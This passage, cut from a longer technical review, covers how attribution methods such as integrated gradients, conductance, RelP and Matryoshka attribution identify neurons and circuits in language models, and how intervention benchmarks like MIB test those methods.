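| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | +4.3% |
| Work location | 58 | 140 | +10.1% |

The damage was quite specific, but "erased" is too strong. BERT could barely predict birthplaces and occupations even before erasure. Citizenship, the relation it predicted best, was damaged the least, and its perplexity after erasure was still lower than any other relation's had been beforehand.

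### Two neurons for singular and plural

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same formula and selection procedure to a rule of grammar. BERT had to choose a determiner that agreed with the noun, as in "Carl cures those horses". This rule isn't a fact, so one might expect different results if the method finds stored knowledge.

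The method identified one neuron for each grammatical number. It selected the plural neuron, in the tenth layer, for every noun paired with "these" or "those". It selected the singular neuron, in the eleventh layer, for 93 per cent of the pairs with "this" and 75 per cent of those with "that". It never selected either neuron for the opposite number. By several measures, grammar was as concentrated in a few neurons as facts were, and in the same upper layers.

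Suppressing the plural neuron lowered the probability of plural words that had not been used to find it, including "both", "two" and "several". It also made "scattered" less likely, although "scattered rioting" is grammatical. Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together, not the grammatical rule.

Suppressing these neurons seldom changed which determiner BERT preferred. Accuracy fell from 100 to 94.8 per cent on this task and by 2.0 to 2.7 points on three similar tasks. For facts, they cite an evaluation by Yao and colleagues in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer between 1.66 and 47.86 per cent of the time, depending on the model and dataset. They conclude that MLP neurons hold "token expression patterns" and not knowledge.

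These results are a good argument against saying that a fact is stored in four neurons, but a weaker one against the attribution scores, which predict changes in probability rather than changes in the top answer. When BERT is nearly certain, the right answer can stay on top even after a large relative fall in its probability. For example, a fall of 29 per cent takes a probability of 0.9 to 0.64, and no other answer can then exceed 0.36. Weak suppression also does not show that the information is absent from MLP neurons, since other neurons may supply the same answer.

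Niu and colleagues found a related weakness in ROME, a method by Meng and colleagues that edits MLP weights in layers chosen by patching. After an edit that moved Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still described Ottawa as the capital of Canada when the prompt began with "Ottawa". The edit changed the model's response to certain words but didn't affect its other ways of expressing the fact. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the model stores the fact at the edited location.

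Later interventions also suggest that factual answers depend on more than a handful of neurons. In *Linear Effect of Neuron Activations in Transformer-based Language Models*, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga changed neurons one at a time and found that many influence factual answers. The effects were close to linear in the activation, and each neuron tended to push a given answer's probability in a consistent direction. In a related paper, *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024), they report that ordinary gradients estimate the size of these effects better than their direction, and that their corrected measure ranks neurons better than the method of Dai and colleagues. Errors in direction matter because Dai and colleagues' knowledge-neuron procedure keeps only neurons with large positive scores.

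### Why neurons give smaller circuits than MLP outputs

Papers sometimes use "neuron" for a coordinate of the MLP output, which is a different unit from the neurons discussed so far. Those neurons are coordinates of the hidden layer, where a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating the vector before the function and back afterward can change the result. For example, ReLU maps $(1, -1)$ to $(1, 0)$. Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives $(\sqrt2, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives $(1, -1)$. Researchers call axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis. The MLP output goes into the residual stream, whose axes one can rotate almost freely without changing what the model computes.

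Scores for the two kinds of unit divide the same credit. The MLP output is a sum of the neurons' activations times their rows of the down projection, so when all the neurons move in a straight line, the output does too. With $\Delta$ for the change from the baseline and $\bar g$ for the average gradient at the output $b$,

$$\sum_i \Delta n_i\,(w_i \cdot \bar g) = \sum_c \Delta b_c\,\bar g_c.$$

The left side adds up LIG scores over neurons, and the right side adds them up over output coordinates. If a single neuron changes by 2, its row is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, and the average gradient is $(1,1,1,1)$, then the neuron scores 4 and each of the four output coordinates scores 1. Keeping the full effect requires either the one neuron or all four coordinates. In Llama 3.1 8B, a row has 4,096 coordinates, so one neuron's effect can be spread over thousands of small scores.

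Arora and colleagues measured the difference on Llama 3.1 8B with a set of subject–verb agreement tasks from Marks and colleagues.

| Task | Example prompt | Correct verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are |
| Verb inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like |
| Verb after a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does |
| Verb after a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have |

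Each prompt has a partner in which the verb's subject has the opposite grammatical number, such as "The parent" for "The parents". The target is the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. The researchers scored units with IG-activations, using the partner prompt as the baseline. They averaged the scores over 300 training pairs for each task, took the $k$ highest-scoring units as the circuit, and tested it on 40 other pairs.

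In the test, they replaced every unit of the same kind outside the circuit with its mean activation. With $m$ for the average target, faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(\text{circuit kept}) - m(\text{all units ablated})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{all units ablated})}.$$

A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model. They also ablated the circuit itself to see how much of the behaviour remained. (The paper calls this second measure "completeness", which has nothing to do with scores adding up.)

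Circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP-output coordinates with similar results. The larger number of available units alone can't explain this, because having more units to choose from doesn't guarantee that a few will suffice. The comparison also weakens earlier evidence that neurons are a poor basis for circuits, because those studies used MLP outputs. With integrated gradients, sparse autoencoder features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons, but the gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to RelP.

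A circuit of a hundred or so neurons isn't a complete mechanism for subject-verb agreement. Only the MLP neurons are ablated, so attention still carries information about the subject to the verb's position. The test prompts also follow the same templates as the training prompts. Agreement may be unusually easy to localise, since Niu and colleagues found strong effects from single neurons in a much smaller model.

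The main pattern held when the researchers dropped the partner prompts and used zero as the baseline. With this baseline, the score compares a neuron's activation with zero, while the test replaces the activation with its mean. A neuron with the same activation on every prompt can therefore get a high score even though replacing its activation changes nothing. Such neurons take up places in the circuit without making it more faithful.

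In Llama's gated MLP blocks, a neuron's activation is the product of two factors, so it can be positive because both are positive or because both are negative. The two cases can correspond to quite different patterns in the text, and the neuron's score doesn't show which one occurred.

### Relevance neurons in search models

Search engines often rank results with a cross-encoder, a model that reads a query and a passage together and scores the passage's relevance. In *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) studied three cross-encoders, MiniLM and two sizes of MonoBERT, on the kind of data they were trained on and on unfamiliar data.

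Neuron Integrated Gradients, Shrikumar and colleagues' fast version of conductance, can score both MLP neurons and attention heads. It starts each neuron at its activation on a baseline input, whereas the knowledge-neuron method starts it at zero. As a result, a neuron that is always on gets little credit under Neuron Integrated Gradients.

A few heads and neurons had most of the influence on the relevance score. Some mattered on every kind of data, while others mattered only on unfamiliar data, especially in the larger models. To find out what these components do, Vast and colleagues extended the method to separate the input into the query, the passage and the special tokens. They found that the query and passage exchange information through most of the layers. Information about relevance then collects at the query's tokens and moves to the opening token in the last few layers. Some of this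 last step is inevitable, because the model computes its score from the opening token. The finding that the information collects at the query first is more informative, because the architecture doesn't require it.

Many of the highest-scoring heads match words between the query and the passage. In early and middle layers they match identical tokens, and in the last layers they match tokens with similar meanings in context. Unlike the MonoBERT models, MiniLM seemed to rely on signs that a passage is irrelevant.

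The study checks the routes between parts of the input using ablation and an information bottleneck, a trained filter that removes as much internal information as it can without changing the output. It uses attribution to decide which individual components matter, so the interventions support its account of how information flows more directly than they support its ranking of neurons.

### Neurons and social bias

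Bias involves a comparison between groups, so a single answer's probability is not an obvious target. *The Devil is in the Neurons* introduced the integrated gap gradient for this reason. For two groups $d_1$ and $d_2$, such as women and men, a neuron's score is

$$n_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial\,\big|P(d_1) - P(d_2)\big|}{\partial n_i}(\alpha n_i)\,d\alpha.$$

This is the knowledge-neuron formula with a new target and an added absolute value. Integrated gradients works for any single number, including the difference between two probabilities, although the paper argues that the method can't be applied directly to bias because it explains one piece of knowledge at a time.

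The absolute value matters if the bias changes direction along the path. Suppose the model favours women by 0.3 when a neuron is off and men by 0.3 when it is on. If only that neuron changes, its score is zero because the gap is the same size at both ends. A signed gap would give it a large score. Zero is appropriate if the aim is to reduce bias by switching neurons off, since switching this one off would only reverse the bias, but not if the aim is to find the neurons that influence how the model treats the two groups.

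Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* that suppressing the selected neurons reduced bias in models such as BERT. They argue that the approach works less well in large language models because neurons in lower layers have little effect on the output, and because it compares only two groups at a time. They replace it with two scores, both with a zero baseline.

- Forward-IG uses prompts such as "The gender of this sensitive person is", and asks which neurons make the model more certain of the group. The target is $1/H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the groups, a measure of uncertainty.
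- Backward-IG states the group and has the model choose a stereotyped word. The target is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the word probabilities differ between groups.

Dividing by entropy gives a lot of weight to prompts on which the model is nearly certain. With two groups, $1/H$ rises from 1.4 to 3.1 as certainty increases from 50 to 90 per cent, and from 18 to 126 as it increases from 99 to 99.9 per cent. Since Lin and colleagues average the scores over prompts, a few such prompts could determine which neurons they select. A separate problem with Backward-IG is that its formula contains one activation per neuron, but a neuron can have a different activation for each group's prompt, so it is unclear what the scores should add up to.

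The "neurons" in this method are coordinates of the final residual stream after normalisation, not MLP neurons. The model has done almost all its processing by this point, so high scores identify the coordinates that express a bias, but not the heads or MLP neurons that produced it.

To reduce bias, Lin and colleagues set the highest-scoring coordinates to a fixed constant. They report that this made three large language models less biased across gender, nationality, profession and religion while largely preserving their performance. This confirms that the chosen coordinates can be used to reduce bias, but it tests the scores less directly, because the scores measure change from zero and the constant need not be zero. Fixing a coordinate also removes everything else it contributed to the logits, because what it adds to each word's logit no longer depends on the prompt.

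## Testing internal attributions by intervention

The faithfulness test from the subject–verb agreement experiments checks a whole ranking of components, whereas switching off one neuron tests only that neuron's score. The test keeps the highest-scoring components as a circuit, patches everything else, and measures how well the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. Faithfulness is 0 if the circuit does no better than a fully patched model and 1 if it matches the full model.

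Testing a circuit by intervention is stricter than comparing it with one found by hand. Hanna and colleagues found that a circuit identified by a fast attribution method can contain mostly the same components as one found by hand and still fail at the task, because it may lack a single essential connection.

### Two scores for a ranking

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark so that different methods face the same tests. It uses four models, the largest of which is Llama 3.1 8B, and four tasks:

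- Indirect object identification (IOI): completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".
- Arithmetic: adding or subtracting numbers of up to two digits.
- MCQA: multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, with the answer stated in the prompt.
- ARC: multiple-choice science questions from school exams, in an easy and a challenging set.

Each prompt has a fixed partner, usually with a different answer, which supplies the activations for patching. The target is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the partner's answer. The benchmark measures faithfulness $f$ at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections to all of them, and condenses the curve into two numbers. With $k$ for the share of connections in the circuit,

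$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average faithfulness, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average gap between the circuit and the full model, and 0 is best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding the parts that make a model good at a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including unwanted behaviour.

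Suppose a ranking is useless, so faithfulness is 0 for every circuit up to half the model and reaches 1 only for the whole model. The benchmark joins its measurements with straight lines, so this ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25 and a CMD of about 0.75. Small circuits hardly affect either number. If faithfulness were 0 for circuits with up to 5 per cent of the connections and 1 for those with 10 per cent or more, CMD would be only 0.07. A low CMD is therefore weak evidence that a small circuit is enough.

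Faithfulness can also exceed 1. A circuit that leaves out components pushing towards the wrong answer may favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which improves CPR and worsens CMD. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods that correctly find harmful components, because the large absolute scores of these components bring them into the circuit early and lower its faithfulness. The objection is fair for small circuits, but a circuit meant to reproduce the whole model must eventually include those components.

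### Scoring connections instead of components

The benchmark has a node setting and an edge setting. A node is an attention head, an MLP block or the model's input. An edge is the contribution of one node's output to the input of a later node. Because every node reads from the residual stream, its input is a sum of earlier outputs, and researchers can patch one term of the sum while leaving the others alone. With $z_u$ for the output of node $u$ in the current run and $z'_u$ for its output on the partner prompt, a later node receives

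$$\sum_{u\ \text{kept}} z_u + \sum_{u\ \text{patched}} z'_u.$$

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so patching them one at a time takes 32,491 forward passes. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. For the edge from $u$ to $v$, the estimated change in the target $F$ is

$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{\partial F}{\partial\,(\text{input of } v)}.$$

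The integrated version, EAP-IG, averages this gradient over blends of the two prompts, as in IG-inputs.

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG on six tasks with GPT-2 small. For subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits had no faithfulness until they contained 1,000 edges, because its single gradient gave far too low a score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block, which EAP-IG found. Integration raised faithfulness by at least 0.2 at every circuit size when the model had to name a capital city's country, and by about 0.1 when it had to choose a later year. On IOI, however, both methods levelled off at around 0.6 with the logit difference as the target, while circuits based on actual patching quickly passed 0.8.

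Surprisingly, EAP-IG did not consistently estimate the effect of each patch more accurately than EAP. Its scores correlated better with the real effects, at above 0.8 on every task, but EAP ranked the full set of edges more accurately. EAP-IG was better at identifying the 50 or so most important edges. Most other edges hardly matter to a circuit, so a method can rank them badly and still do well in the test.

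### Results on Llama 3.1

The table shows CMD scores for Llama 3.1 8B; lower scores are better. Arora and colleagues compiled it in their paper on neuron circuits. They took most of the scores from Mueller and colleagues and added their own for RelP.

| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | MCQA | ARC, easy | ARC, challenging | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
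| Edges, single gradient | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Edges, IG-inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Edges, IG-activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Edges, RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Nodes, single gradient | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Nodes, IG-inputs | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.41 |

All the edge methods are far better than chance, and integration does not improve the average. RelP ties with the single gradient on average and ranks first alone only on the challenging science questions, although Arora and colleagues call it the best attribution method on the benchmark.

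The node scores are worse partly because of how the benchmark measures circuit size. Keeping a node counts as keeping all of its outgoing edges, so node circuits can't be as sparse as edge circuits. The gap between 0.41 and 0.10 is therefore a poor measure of how well the same formula scores nodes compared with edges.

Mueller and colleagues rank IG-inputs first overall across all four models, but its lead over the single gradient on CMD is narrow. Averaged over the 11 combinations of model and task, IG-inputs scores 0.068 and the single gradient 0.075. The single gradient would be slightly ahead without IOI on the half-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, where integration cut CMD from 0.15 to 0.02.

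The choice of baseline made a bigger difference on Llama. When the single-gradient method measured each activation's change from its mean instead of from its value on the partner prompt, its average CMD rose from 0.08 to 0.15. This is expected because the test patches in values from the partner prompt.

### When integration helps

Integration can improve a ranking only if the gradient on the actual prompt is misleading. On IOI and arithmetic, Llama's CMD was already 0.01 with the single gradient, so integration had almost no room to improve it. Saturation of a few essential edges would explain the Qwen result, although nobody checked this directly.

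Integration did worse on some multiple-choice tasks, but the differences are small and inconsistent. On MCQA, which has only 260 questions in total, integration made the score worse for Llama, slightly worse for Qwen and slightly better for Gemma 2. The blended inputs may explain the worse results. The partner prompts in these tasks change the answer letters or the order of the options. Halfway between two such prompts, the embeddings of the letters are mixtures, and the model may not be answering a multiple-choice question at all. Its gradients at that point could then be a poor guide to what it does on the real prompt.

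IG-activations has a different weakness. It moves one sublayer at a time while the model runs on the actual prompt, whereas the benchmark patches most of the model at once. This may have contributed to its high scores on ARC. But it did best in a small model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit. They measured how often each method ranked an edge in the circuit above one outside it, where guessing would give 0.5. IG-activations scored 0.81, the single gradient 0.73 and IG-inputs 0.71. Integration helped much more with nodes, raising the score from 0.30 to 0.62.

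Numerical error matters too. The benchmark uses five integration steps, which may be too few given the noise that Makino and colleagues (2024) found in deep models. The gradient in a deep network can change sharply many times along the path, so a handful of points may miss much of it. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora and colleagues varied the number of steps for IG-inputs on the benchmark's validation data and measured average CPR:

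| Steps | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.82 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 1.61 |
| 30 | 1.29 | not reported |

Five steps were clearly too few for nodes. CPR on IOI with Qwen rose from 0.25 with five steps, no better than a useless ranking, to 1.37 with ten. The benchmark's node scores therefore probably understate how well integration can perform. Ten steps were hardly better than five for edges, so numerical error is a less convincing explanation for the edge results.

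The original benchmark did not include conductance. An appendix to *Matryoshka attribution* adds it for nodes and reports that conductance and IG-inputs "strongly agree", with average CPRs of 0.83 and 0.82 at five steps. The paper infers that activations change at a fairly steady rate as the input moves between prompts, which would make the two formulas nearly equal.

Despite their similar averages, the two methods differ widely on some tasks. On IOI with Llama, conductance scored 0.62 and IG-inputs 0.39, while on addition conductance scored 0.26 and IG-inputs 0.48. Five steps were also too few to approximate IG-inputs accurately, and the paper gives no conductance results with more steps. Two inaccurate approximations can have the same average even if the exact scores are not close, so it is still unclear how well the two methods agree on transformers.

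### RelP and frozen nonlinearities

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, tried to fix the gradient instead of averaging it. Their method, relevance patching, runs the model normally but changes the backward pass according to rules from layer-wise relevance propagation:

- It treats the scaling factor in each normalisation as a constant.
- It treats attention weights as constants.
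- It treats the nonlinear part of an MLP's activation function as a constant.
- It halves the gradient where a gated MLP multiplies its two factors (the half rule).

Many MLP blocks use the function $\text{SiLU}(x) = x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x)$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At $x=2$, SiLU outputs 1.76. The true gradient is 1.09, so the gradient times the input is 2.18, which exceeds the output. If $\sigma(2) = 0.88$ is frozen, meaning it is held constant, the slope is 0.88 and the score is exactly 1.76. The frozen slope is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the current point, so multiplying it by the input gives the correct total change from zero without integration.

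Arora and colleagues prove in their neuron paper that these rules make the scores complete, but the proof assumes a baseline of zero. With a partner prompt as the baseline, the total can be wrong. For example, if $x$ moves from 1 to 2, the output of SiLU rises by 1.03, but the frozen slope gives a rise of 0.88 and the ordinary gradient gives 1.09.

RelP nevertheless predicts the effects of patching well in several models. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared it with attribution patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, RelP's estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the actual effects of patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. On subject–verb agreement in the very small Pythia-70M, RelP's circuits of sparse autoencoder features were about as faithful as those from ten-step integrated gradients.

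On Llama 3.1 8B, RelP's single backward pass did better than ten-step integrated gradients on the same kind of task. About 200 MLP neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the behaviour. RelP improved the results for almost every kind of unit, but not for residual stream features.

The advantage did not extend to larger components. In the node tests in *Matryoshka attribution*, RelP's average CPR was 0.72, below the 1.30 of ten-step IG-inputs. One likely reason is that freezing the attention weights leaves components that determine where a head attends without credit. AttnLRP, which passes some credit through the attention weights, scored 1.32. But freezing can't be the whole explanation, because a version of RelP with ordinary gradients through the queries and keys reached only 0.85.

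Interventions can also test what a group of neurons does. In their neuron paper, Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Using RelP, they identified 257 neurons, chose 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant. This changed the top answer for five of the six groups, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 similar questions, manipulating a single "say a capital" neuron usually changed the answer from the capital to the state.

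This is better evidence for the neurons' roles than a faithfulness score, because the researchers predicted how the answer would change, not just that it would. But it is less systematic, because they chose the neurons by hand and picked a suitable multiplier for each group.

### Learning the ranking

Matryoshka attribution trains a ranking to pass the test. Every component starts with a score $s_j$ of zero, and each training step does the following:

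1. Choose a circuit size $k$ at random.
2. Turn the scores into weights between 0 and 1, $\alpha_j = \sigma(s_j + c)$, choosing $c$ so that the weights add up to $k$.
3. Run the model with each component's output replaced by a mixture: $\alpha_j$ times the value it computes, plus $1-\alpha_j$ times its value on the partner prompt.
4. Change the scores slightly in the direction that makes the model prefer the right answer.

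After training, the components with the $k$ highest scores form the circuit of size $k$, so each circuit contains all the smaller ones.

The first training step is closely related to integrated gradients. All the scores are zero at that point, so every weight is the same fraction, $t = k/N$ for $N$ components. Choosing $k$ at random therefore amounts to choosing a random point on a path that moves every component from its partner value to its actual value. With $a_j(t)$ for the gradient at component $j$ times the difference between its computed value and its partner value, the expected change in its score under plain gradient descent is proportional to

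$$\int_0^1 6t(1-t)\,a_j(t)\,dt,$$

minus the average of this quantity over all components. The factor $6t(1-t)$ gives more weight to the middle of the path, and subtracting the average doesn't affect the ranking. The path resembles the one in the code by Miller and colleagues, which blends components in all layers at once.

In later steps, the weights are no longer equal, so the method measures each component's effect in a model that already gives more weight to the highest-ranked components. Almost all of the improvement comes from this change in weights. Learning raised the average CPR for nodes from 1.33, which is close to that of ten-step integrated gradients, to 2.06.

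On the benchmark's official leaderboard, which uses a secret test set, Matryoshka attribution had a CPR score of 5.6 for edges, and the runner-up had 1.95. On average, its circuits therefore favored the right answer 5.6 times as strongly as the full model did, which makes them very good at the task but poor copies of the model. CMD measures the average distance of this ratio from 1, so theirs must be at least 5.6 − 1 = 4.6, far worse than that of a random ranking.

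Arora and colleagues recognise this problem and add a measure called compactness. It is the share of prompts on which the circuit ranks the right answer above the partner's, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale so that small circuits count for more. The table gives averages over tasks. The neuron results are for Llama only.

| | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Edges, integrated gradients (5 steps) | 1.56 | 0.93 |
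| Edges, Matryoshka | 6.59 | 0.83 |
| Edges, Matryoshka trained mostly on small circuits | 6.29 | 0.92 |
| MLP neurons, integrated gradients (10 steps) | 1.47 | 0.60 |
| MLP neurons, Matryoshka | 6.22 | 0.56 |
| MLP neurons, Matryoshka trained mostly on small circuits | 3.90 | 0.62 |

The learned ranking scores far higher than integrated gradients on CPR, but not on compactness. The two methods work about equally well for finding a small circuit that still gets the answer right. The learned ranking is much better at finding components that strengthen the right answer and leaving out those that weaken it.

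### A limit on complete and linear scores

The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues (2024), that complete and linear methods can fail to beat guessing, concerns how the output responds to changes near the actual input. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Completeness then fixes that score:

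$$\text{score}_i = f_i(x_i) - f_i(x'_i).$$

The score depends only on the two endpoints. For example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the functions $f(x) = x$ and $f(x) = 3x - 2x^2$ both equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so $x$ scores 1 in both. But the slope at the input is $+1$ for the first function and $-1$ for the second, so someone who knows only the score cannot tell whether increasing $x$ slightly would raise or lower the output.

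This argument holds only if the model could be either function, which is true of neural networks because they can represent both. It also requires that the person judging knows nothing about the model except the score, and that the question is about small changes near the input rather than a return to the baseline.

None of these assumptions is specific to a model's inputs. If $x$ is the activation of a hidden neuron, LIG and conductance also give 1 in both cases, because they are complete and linear in the function above the layer. IG-inputs isn't complete in general, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but it also gives 1 in both cases if the neuron's activation rises steadily along the path.

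The theorem has much weaker implications for patching. Resetting $x$ to its baseline lowers the output by 1 in both functions, exactly matching the score. Whenever the target is a sum of separate functions of each neuron, a complete and linear score gives the exact effect of resetting any neuron. The theorem also shows only what can happen, and in trained models, gradient-based scores often correlate strongly with the effects of patching.

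The theorem doesn't cover Matryoshka attribution, because adding the same number to every score changes nothing, so the scores have no meaningful total. Arora and colleagues consider it more important that the method directly optimises the result the user wants, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. The drawback is that the scores only rank components and don't measure how large their effects are.

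### What single-component tests miss

When components don't interact, complete and linear scores exactly predict the effect of resetting a component, so any errors in their predictions in patching tests must come from interactions. Patching components one at a time also mishandles interactions, because it misses components that can replace each other and counts the same effect twice when it requires two components together.

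For the smaller models in the benchmark, Mueller and colleagues patched every edge separately, which gives the exact effects that attribution only estimates. The resulting ranking was the best on IOI with GPT-2, with a CMD of 0.02. With Qwen, it scored 0.49, worse than the single-gradient estimate of the same effects (0.15) and IG-inputs (0.02). Exact patching is slow, so they used fewer examples for it, which may explain part of the difference. They also note that testing edges independently may not predict what happens when many change together.

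The node results in *Matryoshka attribution* point the same way:

| How the ranking was made | Average CPR, nodes |
|---|---|
| Restore one node while the rest of the model runs on the partner prompt | 0.28 |
| Patch one node while the rest runs on the actual prompt | 1.15 |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | 1.30 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 |

Restoring single nodes was almost useless, probably because most answers need several nodes working together. Integrated gradients did better than either exact measurement, even though it only approximates an integral. It measures gradients while many components are partly changed, which is closer to the test conditions.

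Accounting for every possible interaction would mean patching every subset of components. A model with 1,000 nodes has $2^{1000}$ subsets, so any practical method has to choose which combinations to examine. Looking at many components together doesn't guarantee a better ranking either. Uniform gradient sampling, which learns which edges to keep by considering many at once, scored 0.20 on MCQA with Qwen, worse than the single gradient's 0.07.

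A ranking can also do well on joint tests and still be wrong about individual components. If two heads are interchangeable, a small circuit needs only one of them, so a ranking can put one near the top and the other near the bottom even though they do the same thing. Gradient times activation beat conductance in the 2018 ablation correlations, but these came from switching off one filter at a time, so they do not show which method would choose the better set of filters.
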